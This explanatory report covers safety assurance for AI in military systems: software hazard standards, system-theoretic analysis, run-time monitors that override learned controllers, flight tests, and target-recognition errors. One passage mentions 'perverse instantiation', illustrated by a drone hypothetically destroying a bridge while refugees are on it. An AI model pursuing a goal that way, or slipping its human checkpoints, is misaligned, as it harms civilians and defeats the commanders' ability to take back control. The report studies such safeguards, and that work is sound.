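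Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, work out what a human check would involve for the same two robots. For each step of the delivery, they ask whether a person can observe the robot, predict its next move and direct it. Their control screen lets the operator check the recipient visually, take over the steering, cancel the delivery or switch from the neural network to a conventional recognition method. They argue that with a person involved, the function is less critical and "no code check is required."

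Adding an operator to the design changes the rating right away, but it reduces the danger only if the operator catches mistakes. The safety standard ranks design changes as the most effective safety measure, followed by protective devices, warnings, and finally procedures and training. An operator who has to notice a problem on a screen and react to it depends mostly on the weaker measures.

The remedy is weakest when the AI is the only component that receives the data, a possibility that Nagy and Sivapragasam acknowledge. Suppose an operator must approve every attack, and the munition's network mistakes 1 bus in 100 for a military truck. If the operator watches the live video and catches nine in ten of these mistakes, the munition will attack 1 bus in 1,000. If the screen shows only the word "truck" and a confidence score, the operator cannot spot the mistakes, and the munition will attack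 1 bus in 100.

On a careful reading, the standard rates the two designs differently. Category 3 is for designs with redundant sources of safety information and independent protections. The operator who sees only a label has neither, so the network belongs in category 2 at best. That returns its index to 1, which means code analysis is required again.

Properly checking the network's output requires information that has not passed through it. The operator could see the raw video, or a second sensor of another type could measure the vehicle's size or heat. Independent limits on the time and area of an attack would also help, but they would not protect the bus if it were within them.

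Some weapons have no such second source in time. A missile defense crew, for example, cannot interpret raw radar signals in a few seconds. If no other sensor or software can confirm the network's output, the network stays at index 1 with unfinished tasks, and the program has to record a high risk. Engineers could also lower the index by making the mishap less severe, but that is rarely possible for a lethal weapon because a single death is already catastrophic.

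### Design precepts for AI

Several of the 2021 guide's design precepts can limit the harm a learned function does, even if nobody can explain how it works.

A crewless system should have an abort function that puts it in a safe state, and the operator should always be able to revoke an autonomous mode. The Department of Defense guide adds that if one drone ignores a group abort, the operator needs a way to abort it individually. The guide also gives an example of a badly chosen safe state. A crewless boat with a snapped steering cable spun in circles until it ran out of gas, and a remote shut-off switch would have been better.

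Designers should also separate safety software from other software, both physically and functionally. For example, a ground robot can use AI to choose its path while a separate processor checks that the path will not make the robot roll over. Engineers can verify this check with ordinary methods because it is short and based on known physics. There is no comparably simple way to check whether an AI has correctly identified a vehicle as a bus.

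Under the precept on common-cause failures, designers should also minimize single-point failures, in which one fault is enough to cause serious harm, but they need not eliminate every one. For weapons, the guide recommends separate arm and fire commands, each requiring a distinct action by the controller. The two commands should not both originate inside the launching vehicle, so that a faulty onboard network cannot arm and fire the weapon by itself.

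If software continues to learn in the field, any change to its decisions after testing invalidates the tests. Weapons that left the factory identical may also begin to behave differently if each learns from its own missions. The guide recommends that a system not use newly learned behavior that affects safety until engineers have validated it. The system can store what it has learned for them to examine later. Elsewhere, the guide weakens this recommendation by allowing commanders to switch learning on during a mission if the expected benefit outweighs the risk of using untested behavior.

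Under the last of these precepts, autonomous functions should engage only targets that an authorized person has defined beforehand. The person's approval should expire after a time that suits the mission, and a weapon that loses contact or develops a critical fault should not pick new targets. The guide's explanation refers to individual targets and specific target groups, so "any military truck in this area" would probably be too broad without senior review. Even if an officer selects one particular truck, the network may mistake a bus for it and steer the munition into the bus.

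None of these precepts is binding. Program managers can depart from them if they document their reasons and the responsible official accepts any added risk.

The guide also lists "perverse instantiation" among the safety challenges of autonomy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used this term for a machine that achieves the goal it was given in a way its designers never wanted. For instance, a drone ordered to keep a convoy from crossing a river might do so by destroying the bridge while refugees are on it, without any component failing.

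The warning was early for a weapons safety manual, although researchers had discussed the problem for years. The guide calls it "completely unknown" whether designers can achieve full autonomy and still prevent a machine's goals from diverging from those of its commanders. It therefore says a person must always be able to take back control. That works only if someone recognizes a bad plan in time, so the guide also proposes deterministic checkpoints, where a person or simple verified software reviews the AI's plans.

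### The unfinished revision of the standard

Air Force officials recognized the gap in the safety standard before the Navy study appeared. In January 2021 they drafted a new version, MIL-STD-882F. Its cover letter, quoted in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023), calls the existing guidance on AI "woefully lacking." The draft was to include a separate criticality index for AI, but the drafters had not finished it.

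The following month, DoD officials decided to set up a working group to consider whether to revise or replace the standard. US law requires federal agencies to use commercial standards where practical, so the group looked for one. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) reports that the group identified 31 candidates, found only one worth a full evaluation, and rejected that one in December 2022. The rejected standard had no mandatory risk matrix and too little guidance on hazards that involve hardware, software and people.

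The DoD amended its own standard on September 27, 2023, with Change 1, which added the reduction of civilian harm to the standard's aims and defined the term. None of the changes Hales lists concerns AI. The DoD plan that led to the amendment had called for safety reviews to consider features such as an abort after launch, which could help when a network picks the wrong target. But the amendment's new wording, as Hales summarizes it, refers only to civilian-harm requirements in general.

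The working group began searching the standard for gaps in May 2023 and expected the search to take two or three months. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that the group had found 62 gaps by October 2024. It had scheduled six meetings to review them. Version F still needed a recommendation from the group and approval from the DoD's standardization council, and a version G would follow it.

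Version F does not appear to have come into force. The Department of the Air Force (2026) still refers to MIL-STD-882E with Change 1 in a safety supplement for one of its test centers, dated May 1, 2026. GlobalSpec's catalog of engineering standards also lists that edition as current (*Standard Practice System Safety*, 2023).

A contract that cites the standard therefore requires a company to carry out the software tasks from 2012, and checks specific to AI apply only if the program adds them. The program could use the fourteen tasks that Nagy drew up for the Navy in 2022, which Green summarizes. These cover development from requirements to testing, and each gives developers questions for judging how far to trust an AI function.

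### Unsafe commands from working parts

A new index for AI would still rate software one function at a time. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed, starts with the whole system. Analysts using it treat an accident as a failure of control and look for commands that would be unsafe in a given situation, even if no part has broken.

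Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, with the commands going down and the feedback coming back up. For the loitering munition, the diagram would include the commander, the operator, the network and the flight controls. The analysts take each command in turn and ask how it could be unsafe:

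| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Someone or something gives it when it causes harm | The network orders a dive at a bus |
| It does not come when needed | The operator does not abort as a crowd gathers, because the camera's view is too narrow to show it |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | An abort arrives when the munition is too close to turn away |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | An approval remains valid after the truck has left and a bus has parked in its place |

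Finally, the analysts work out what could cause each unsafe command and write rules to prevent it. In the second example, a rule might require a wider camera view, which no test of the camera's reliability would have shown to be necessary. In the last example, a rule might set a short expiry time for approvals.

A fault tree that covers only broken parts can miss hazards that arise when nothing is broken. One of Leveson's lessons for AI, as listed by Green, is that reliable software is not necessarily safe, as when a munition hits a civilian airport's radar. The DoD's standard partly covers such hazards, since its software appendix already includes instructions to look for functions that happen at the wrong time or in the wrong order.

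STPA also leaves the main difficulty with neural networks unsolved. It can produce the rule that the munition must never dive at a bus, but it cannot show that the network will follow the rule or estimate how often it will break it. Engineers need other evidence about the network for that. STPA is most useful for finding where a design needs an independent check.

### Khlaaf's objection to model evaluations

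AI companies often present evaluations as evidence that a model is safe. In an evaluation, testers give the model a set of tasks and score its answers. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer and chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that such scores do not amount to safety assurance.

Khlaaf argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that engineers can assess a system's risk only for a defined use in defined conditions. A general-purpose model has no such limits, so a score for the model alone cannot establish that a system built on it is safe. Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West apply this reasoning to military AI in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They accuse AI companies of replacing established safety methods with vaguer ones, and argue that AI models in defense should meet the same risk thresholds as other safety-critical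 systems.

Suppose the munition's network correctly labels 99 percent of the vehicles in an evaluation. If it had the same error rate in the field and examined 1,000 civilian vehicles a day, it would mislabel about ten of them. The score cannot be used to tell whether those ten would be parked cars or full buses, or whether anything would stop the munition from attacking them, so a hazard analysis has to address both questions.

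One reply is that evaluations can still contribute to safety assurance. If testers use the munition's camera and match the weather and mix of vehicles it will encounter, the error rate is useful evidence for the hazard analysis. This is compatible with Khlaaf's argument against using the score as a substitute for that analysis.

A harder objection to answer is that established methods do not yet work for neural networks either, as the Navy study found, so a strict demand for them could keep networks out of many weapons. Khlaaf's supporters could accept that outcome, arguing that a weapon should not be in use if nobody can show it is safe. Critics could respond that tired soldiers or older weapons might hit more civilians. That is possible, but showing it would require a comparison under the same battlefield conditions, which a general evaluation of the model does not provide.

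The DoD's standard allows a senior official to accept a high risk, so it does not ban a network that engineers cannot fully analyze. That official might approve the weapon because of a good evaluation score, but the program must still record the risk as high until the required tasks are complete.

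## Monitors that override a learned controller

Engineers who cannot fully analyze a neural network can still check each command before it takes effect, an approach they call run-time assurance. A complex, unverified controller proposes an action, and a simple, verified monitor predicts whether the action would keep the vehicle within a set of safe conditions. If not, a verified backup takes over.

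*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial whose lead author works for the US Air Force, points out that the monitor does not depend on how the main controller works. The controller could be a person, a conventional program or a neural network, so developers can retrain the network without verifying the monitor again. The tutorial adds that engineers still need some confidence in the controller, and that they should not use a monitor where a simple controller could do the job, because a monitor adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for a cyberattack.

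### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, a common form of run-time assurance, has five parts. The table shows what each could be in a drone that must stay inside a geofence, a boundary drawn on a map.

| Part | In the drone |
|---|---|
| Plant (the vehicle under control) | The airframe, motors and sensors |
| Primary controller | A neural network that steers the drone as it searches |
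| Backup controller | A short routine that brakes and then hovers |
| Safety monitor | A check that compares the distance to the fence with the distance needed to stop |
| Decision logic | A switch that passes on either the network's command or the backup's |

The backup has to end in a condition the vehicle can hold indefinitely. A ground robot can stop and a multirotor drone can hover, but an airplane has to keep moving, so its backup usually ends with the airplane circling over a clear area.

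Designers also have to decide when the network gets control back. If the network regains control as soon as the danger has passed, control may switch repeatedly between the network and the backup, which wears out the motors that move the control surfaces. A "latched" design prevents this by keeping the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as an operator looking at the problem.

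### When the monitor has to act

A vehicle can still be within its limits when it is too late to keep it there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but which no driver could stop in time. The monitor therefore has to check whether the vehicle is in the safe set, which contains only the states from which the backup can keep it within its limits from then on.

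The switching condition is

apply u_des if F(x, u_des) is in S; otherwise apply u_b.

Here x is the vehicle's current state, such as its position and speed, and u_des is the network's proposed command. F predicts the state one time step later, S is the safe set, and u_b is the backup's command. Because the check uses the predicted state, the backup takes over while the vehicle is still in the safe set.

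For a simple vehicle, engineers can work out the safe set in advance. For a complex one, the monitor can simulate the backup maneuver many times a second and check whether the path stays within the limits. This avoids much of the mathematics, but the prediction is less accurate for longer maneuvers.

Consider a drone that flies straight at its geofence at 40 m/s. Half a second passes between the monitor's decision and the start of braking, and the drone then slows by 8 m/s every second. With speed v, delay t and braking a, the distance it needs is

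v × t + v² / (2a) = 40 × 0.5 + 40² / (2 × 8) = 20 + 100 = 120 m.

The monitor must act when the fence is 120 m away. If the conditions change and the monitor still acts at 120 m, the drone crosses the fence:

| Conditions | Margin needed | Result if the monitor acts at 120 m |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 120 m | Stops at the fence |
| Delay of 1 second | 140 m | Crosses by 20 m |
| Drone is 50 m closer to the fence than it estimates | 170 m | Crosses by 50 m |
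| Both | 190 m | Crosses by 70 m |
| Speed of 80 m/s, other conditions as in the first row | 440 m | Crosses by 320 m |

With the 50 m position error, the drone is still flying at about 28 m/s when it reaches the fence. Engineers can measure a delay on the ground and allow for it, but the monitor may not be able to detect a position error in flight. A false satellite signal could also shift the position estimate by far more than 50 m. No fixed margin protects against that, so the monitor needs a second source of position data, such as inertial sensors or a ground radar.

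An airplane cannot brake to a hover, so it has to turn away. If it turns with a sideways acceleration of 8 m/s², the radius of the turn is v²/a, or 200 m, and the margin grows to 220 m. A margin of 120 m would require twice the sideways acceleration.

### Control barrier functions

A Simplex switch leaves the network in full control until the last moment and then takes all control away. A control barrier function instead restricts the network's commands gradually as the vehicle nears a limit.

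The method needs a model of the vehicle in the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, and it allows only commands that satisfy

∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- **x** is the vehicle's state.
- **u** is the command.
- **f(x)** is how the state changes when the command is zero.
- **g(x)** is how strongly the command affects that change.
- **h(x)** is the safety margin, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge.
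- **∇h(x)** is the gradient of h, meaning how fast the margin changes as each part of the state changes.
- **α** is a function that is zero when the margin is zero and grows with it.

The first two terms add up to the rate at which the margin changes. The inequality therefore lets the margin shrink quickly when it is large, more slowly when it is small, and not at all once it reaches zero. Among the commands that satisfy the inequality, the filter picks the one closest to the network's command. If the network's command already satisfies it, the filter doesn't change it.

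For the drone, let d be the distance to the fence, v the speed toward it, and u the acceleration toward it, which can be anything from −8 to 8 m/s². A suitable margin is the distance left over after full braking, h = d − v²/16. With α(h) equal to h times 1 per second, the inequality becomes

u ≤ 8 × (h/v − 1).

At 40 m/s, this gives:

| Distance to the fence | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed |
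|---|---|---|
| 180 m | 80 m | 8 m/s² (no restriction) |
| 140 m | 40 m | 0 (the drone may hold its speed) |
| 120 m | 20 m | −4 m/s² (half braking) |
| 100 m | 0 | −8 m/s² (full braking) |

The half-second delay would add about 20 m to each distance.

The distance to the fence alone would not work as the margin, because a command to brake changes the speed first and the distance only afterward. The command u would therefore not appear in the inequality, and the filter could not restrict it. Even with a better margin, the method fails if the vehicle reaches a state in which no available command satisfies the inequality. Hobbs and colleagues describe the key challenge as finding a large enough safe set that avoids this. The mathematical guarantee also applies to the model of the vehicle, and a real aircraft in gusty wind will depart from that model.

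### Standards and deterministic checkpoints

The standards organization ASTM International published F3269, a standard for this kind of design, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. It covers uncrewed aircraft that contain complex functions. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls the two editions the first recommendations for certifying run-time assurance. It also says run-time assurance is the most likely way to certify advanced controllers in the near term, until engineers can prove the properties of neural networks directly.

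The standard's design surrounds a "non-pedigreed" function, such as a neural network, with a "pedigreed" framework of a safety monitor and one or more recovery functions. One recovery function might keep the aircraft from hitting the ground, and another might keep it out of a no-fly zone. The framework needs stronger evidence of correctness than the function it guards. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) warns against building the monitor into the AI function, because both would then need the same level of assurance. Developers would have to either accept a monitor no more trustworthy than the network or verify the network to the monitor's standard, which the design is meant to avoid.

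Even with a good monitor, developers still have some work to do on the network. Civil aviation grades software from level A, the strictest, to level E. According to the same paper, if the monitor has to meet level A, current processes still require the AI function to meet at least level C. Military certification has a similar difficulty. The U.S. Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022), an advisory to its aircraft programs, says learned functions typically don't meet all of the service's expectations for verifying software. It says programs may need special architectures and a tailored set of standards, and advises them to consult the airworthiness office early.

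The Department of Defense's 2021 guide to crewless systems cites the ASTM standard as one way to build a deterministic checkpoint, where a person or verified software reviews the AI's plans. In a supervised autonomous system, the reviewer can step in, while in a semi-autonomous one the plan needs the reviewer's approval. Deterministic checkpoints are a broader category than run-time assurance because they include human approval as well as automatic monitors. A checkpoint can also confirm that the software is in the right mode and making decisions at a suitable pace.

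Deterministic software is easier to verify because it always gives the same answer to the same input. If a checkpoint is independent enough to count as a protection under the DoD's safety standard, it may also lower the level of rigor the network needs.

### The ground collision system on the F-16

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity over Arizona. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The instructor, in another aircraft, called three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the jet level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

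Auto GCAS is a Simplex design with a human as the primary controller. It continuously predicts the path a recovery would take and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. When the predicted path, plus a buffer, touches the terrain, the system takes over. On the F-16, its only maneuver is to roll the wings level and pull up at 5 g.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 saves and 13 pilots. The laboratory says that 75 percent of F-16 deaths come from flying a working aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98 percent of these crashes. The F-35 received the system in 2019.

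These saves are strong evidence that a simple monitor can take over a fast aircraft at the right moment, but weaker evidence about learned controllers, because Auto GCAS contains no machine learning and an unconscious pilot does not resist the recovery. A neural network might send unsafe commands throughout a flight, or fly close to the limits for hours, so the monitor would have to intervene far more often.

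The two cases also differ when the monitor fails. Auto GCAS does not activate if a subsystem it depends on has failed, so that a broken navigation unit cannot make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull toward the ground. When that happens, the aircraft still has a trained pilot. If the monitor on an uncrewed aircraft shut down like this, an unverified network would be flying the aircraft with nothing to override it. Designers of such an aircraft should treat the loss of the monitor as a failure that ends the mission.

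### Flights with learned controllers

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the DoD, studied monitors for learned controllers in its Assured Autonomy program. After 18 months, DARPA (2020) reported successful demonstrations on air, land and underwater vehicles by teams at Boeing, Northrop Grumman and an Army research center.

Boeing's test case was an experimental system that uses a neural network to keep a taxiing aircraft on the runway centerline. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) searched for failures in a flight simulator, traced their causes and retrained the network, which removed several of them. Another team put a monitor around the network. The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal describes a demonstration in which this team gave a learned component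 a simulated defect, and the monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Unlike retraining, a monitor can catch failures that testers have missed, provided that these push the aircraft toward a limit the monitor checks.

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program went further and let learned controllers fly the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test new flight controls. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the controllers taught themselves to dogfight in billions of simulations and consistently beat human pilots in simulation. But the simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, so the developers had to add one before the first live dogfights.

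The X-62A already had a separate safety system from the late 1990s, and engineers left it unchanged when they installed the AI. The Air Current reports that the system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disengages the experimental controller, steadies the jet and hands it to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told the publication that every test of these "completely unproven robots" had been no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

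AI first flew the X-62A in late 2022. DARPA (2023) reported no major issues but some differences from the simulations. After 21 test flights, the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 in September 2023. It started with defensive maneuvers and worked up to nose-to-nose engagements, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to DefenseScoop (2024). Developers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the program. Edwards Air Force Base says the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights.

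That record is encouraging, but it doesn't include how often the automatic trips disengaged the AI, which would better measure how much the flights depended on them. The tests also left out much of real combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the X-62A does not use real-world sensors or face contested environments or uncooperative enemies.

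An uncrewed aircraft needs a different arrangement because nobody is aboard to take over. In July 2023 learned controllers flew the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed jet. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes three layers of protection. The aircraft cut off the AI if it exceeded speed or altitude limits, and clipped any command that was too large. The AI had been trained to stay within the limits and would also disable itself if it exceeded them. A remote pilot could switch the AI off at any time.

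Before the flights, the test team used system-theoretic process analysis to look for gaps in these protections. It found several:

- The limiters checked each command separately, so they could pass two commands that were safe alone but dangerous together.
- They had no memory of earlier commands, so the AI could rock the aircraft harder and harder without any single command being too large.
- Testers could not easily change the cut-off limits, so they could not test the cut-off without flying the aircraft to its real limits.
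- The remote pilot had no direct sign of whether the AI was flying, because "autonomy mode" could be on when the AI was not in control.

Bowers and Thomas call the protections "effective but imperfect." The team found the gaps after the aircraft's design was final, so the team had to cover some of them with test procedures. The first two gaps show why a monitor should predict where the aircraft is going, since clipping commands is simpler but does not keep an aircraft inside a safe set.

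A filter that does make such predictions flew on the X-62A in September 2024. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system based on control barrier functions that mixes the pilot's command with that of a backup maneuver, a level 180-degree turn:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command.

The weight λ is close to 0 when the predicted safety margin is large and rises to 1 as the margin falls to zero. In 14 tests over five flights, a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, g-force and position. The jet never crossed its geofence or left its permitted altitude band, which in one test ran from 18,700 to 22,700 feet.

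The results also had flaws. The g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the jet's response was more complicated than the model's. When the pilot kept pushing against the altitude floor, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between pilot and filter. The filter began to act well before the aircraft reached the floor. A stronger intervention would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot with less control.

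A pilot who tries to break the limits is a demanding test, though a neural network might find weaknesses that a person would not. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had paired a related safety filter with a neural network, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

In early 2026 the X-62A took on a harder task in a project called Have Remy. When the aircraft detected a simulated missile launch, the AI took control and tried to evade the missile with maneuvers at the limits of the jet's performance, according to Army Recognition. The Aviationist (2026) reports that the project also tested algorithms that track how closely the AI's behavior in flight matches its behavior in simulation. These could warn that the AI has met conditions its training did not cover, before the aircraft nears any physical limit. But the X-62A is crewed,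 so these flights do not show what an uncrewed aircraft should do after a monitor rejects its controller.

### False alarms and conflicts

A monitor that acts too early can be almost as harmful as one that acts too late, because people will turn it off. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to disable the system and lose its protection. The designers therefore ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering.

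In 1995, to find out what pilots would regard as interference, researchers had them dive at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers treated an activation as acceptable if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a recovery would still clear the ground. Pilots can also choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, which gives less protection.

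Larger buffers have a similar drawback for a drone. Suppose its geofence is a square with sides of 1 km. With a margin of 120 m on every side, the drone can fly at 40 m/s in any direction within 58 percent of the area. If engineers raise the margin to 190 m to allow for a longer delay and a position error, that share falls to 38 percent. An enemy who knows about the monitor could also exploit it, for example by jamming the drone's navigation until the monitor makes it abandon its mission.

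Several monitors on one aircraft can conflict. If a drone is diving near its geofence, the ground monitor may make it level its wings and pull up. At 40 m/s, a three-second pull-up could carry it 120 m forward, using up the whole margin that the geofence monitor needs.

One solution is to rank the dangers and deal with the most urgent first, as a pilot would. Hobbs and colleagues note that this keeps each monitor simple, but that the aircraft may cross the geofence while avoiding the ground. The alternative is a single system that looks for a maneuver within every limit. It makes better choices but takes much more time and money to develop. Singletary and colleagues reduced the problem by using a level turn as the backup, which suits several limits at once because it leads away from the fence without changing altitude.

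The right ranking also depends on what the aircraft carries. With a pilot aboard, avoiding the ground should usually come first. For an armed drone at the edge of a town, crashing into an empty field may be better than crossing the geofence. Copying the ranking from a crewed fighter could therefore be dangerous.

A controller that adapts during flight may also work against its monitor, because it can respond to the monitor's corrections as if they were a fault in the aircraft and counteract them more strongly. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) presents a design that avoids this conflict and keeps the aircraft within its flight limits. Turning off learning during missions would be simpler for aircraft that can do without it.

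### Hazards that a monitor cannot measure

Every limit in these flights was a quantity that instruments can measure, such as altitude, speed, g-force or distance, and the specification for the geofence fits on one line. The method requires measurable limits. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* notes that run-time assurance needs a monitor specification that engineers can implement correctly.

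No such line separates people who are lawful targets from people who are not, so there is no margin h that falls steadily to zero as a target becomes unlawful. A person's legal status can depend on whether they are fighting, surrendering or wounded, or are a farmer with a shovel, and two people with different legal status may look the same to a camera.

A second neural network could check the first one's targets and catch some mistakes, but it would be as hard to verify as the first, so it could not serve as the verified monitor.

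Simple monitors can still limit the damage from a wrong choice of target. Using only a position, a clock, a map and a counter, they can stop an attack outside a set area, after a set time, or within a set distance of places on a no-strike list, such as hospitals. They can also cap the number of attacks.

A time limit, for example, gives the network fewer chances to make a mistake. Suppose a munition examines one civilian vehicle a minute, and its network has an independent 1 in 100 chance of mistaking each one for a military truck. If the munition searches for an hour, the chance of at least one mistake is about 45 percent. If a monitor ends the search after ten minutes, the chance falls to just under 10 percent. The munition will also find fewer real targets, and the network is no better at judging any particular vehicle.

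A no-strike check depends on its list in the same way. It can protect a hospital that has been in the same place for years if the munition's position estimate is accurate, but not a clinic that moved into a school the day before or a bus on an ordinary road, because neither is on the list.

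## Target recognition: errors, attacks and abstention

A monitor can keep a munition inside its assigned area, but what the munition attacks there depends on automatic target recognition, the software that labels objects in sensor images. According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, this software detects an object, classifies it, for example as a vehicle or a building, and then tracks it as it moves.

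A target recognition system can mislabel an object for several reasons. Fog may obscure the object, or the camera may view it from an angle missing from the training images. If those images show trucks only in fields, the network may learn to recognize the field instead of the truck. The object may also be a decoy, such as an inflatable tank. The network's confidence in a label may be far higher than its real accuracy. Later steps rarely correct these errors, since a tracker will follow a bus mislabeled as a truck as steadily as it would follow a real truck.

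### Distribution shift

Distribution shift occurs when the data a model receives in use are distributed differently from its training data. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives this as one reason good benchmark scores do not guarantee reliable operation. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several forms of shift. In the table, x is an image, y is its correct label, and the examples are hypothetical.

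| Form | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The images, p(x) | The first snow covers the roads and the vehicles |
| Label shift | How common each label is, p(y), while each kind of object looks the same as before | The tanks withdraw and leave mostly civilian traffic |
| Concept shift | The correct label for the same image, p(y given x) | Fighters start to use a model of pickup that only farmers drove before |

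More training images can help a target recognition system cope with snow, but they cannot help it tell a farmer's pickup from a fighter's, because the two trucks look the same in an image.

The 2025 paper also describes sampling bias, in which some classes are rare or missing in the training data because examples were too expensive, dangerous or uncommon to collect. Military developers face this constantly, since they can photograph their own trucks whenever they like but not an enemy's missile launchers.

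A US Air Force test disclosed in 2021 is the best-known military example of distribution shift. Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental program that was trained on one sensor's oblique view of a single surface-to-surface missile. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program was correct about 25 percent of the time. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the result cannot show which change lowered accuracy the most.

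### What the network recognizes

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) reports experiments that separate some of these causes. The experiments studied networks that identify vehicles in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images, which can be taken at night and through cloud. The field's standard test for more than 25 years has been MSTAR, a public set of images of ten types of military vehicle, on which good networks score about 99 percent.

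Shaya blanked out the middle of every MSTAR image, including the vehicle, and left only a thin frame of ground. A network trained and tested on these frames still identified the correct vehicle 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Researchers had known since 2004 that the ground in MSTAR's training and test images reveals which vehicle is shown, but it remained unclear whether newer data had the same problem.

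Shaya used ATRNet-STAR, a much larger dataset that covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. The network was trained on images from sandstone and bare soil, then tested on images from a factory, a town and woodland. Random guessing among the 40 types would be correct 2.5 percent of the time.

| What the network could see | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
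|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Only the vehicle | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Only the background | 75.6% | 6.9% |

Hiding the background lowered the network's accuracy by 2 points in familiar scenes and raised it by 8 points in new ones, so the background had been causing errors there. Even with the background hidden, the network still got more than two-thirds of the vehicles in new scenes wrong. Reliance on the background therefore explains only a small part of the drop in accuracy from familiar to new scenes.

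A larger model, SARATR-X, did not solve this problem, although it had been trained on about 180,000 radar images before Shaya adapted it to the same task. It relied on the background more than the first network did and scored 16.8 percent in new scenes. Shaya warns against ranking the two models on this result, because they ranked in the opposite order on the official benchmark.

In a second experiment, Shaya varied the radar's downward angle and kept the number of training images fixed. Accuracy averaged 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. Spreading the images over more angles did not help.

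The most worrying result for weapons concerns gaps in the training images. When no vehicle type had training images within 45 degrees of the test angle, accuracy was 22.4 percent. When only a few types lacked images at that angle, accuracy on those types fell to 9.0 percent, because the network misclassified most of their images as the other types. If an army trained a network on many images of enemy trucks but few of local buses, the network could similarly misclassify buses as enemy trucks.

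These networks had to choose among 40 similar vehicles, which is harder than telling a truck from a bus, so the percentages do not carry over to a particular weapon. The drop is still large enough to justify distrusting any accuracy figure reported without the terrain and viewing angle. Shaya recommends publishing the background-only score, the vehicle-only score and the angle gap alongside the accuracy figure.

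The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes imagery for the US military and intelligence services, has begun accrediting models against set criteria and describing them on a standard model card. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the agency has accredited two models. Shaya's controls would be useful additions to that card.

### Calibration

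In the Air Force test, the program's overconfidence troubled Simpson more than its low accuracy. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" because it "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time."

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For every confidence level c,

P(label is correct, given confidence c) = c.

If a calibrated network labels 100 vehicles as trucks with 90 percent confidence, about 90 of them are trucks. The Air Force program's confidence differed from its accuracy by 65 percentage points.

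Calibration holds only on average, so a calibrated network can still be overconfident about some kinds of target. Suppose a network examines 900 trucks and 100 buses and reports 90 percent confidence each time. It labels 850 of the trucks and 50 of the buses correctly, or 900 of the 1,000 vehicles. Its confidence matches its accuracy over the whole group, but it gets half the buses wrong.

Developers can often fix a model's overconfidence on familiar data by comparing its confidence scores with how often it is correct on test images, then rescaling the scores. If the battlefield differs from those images, the rescaled scores may be wrong again, and developers cannot correct them without accurately labeled images from the new location.

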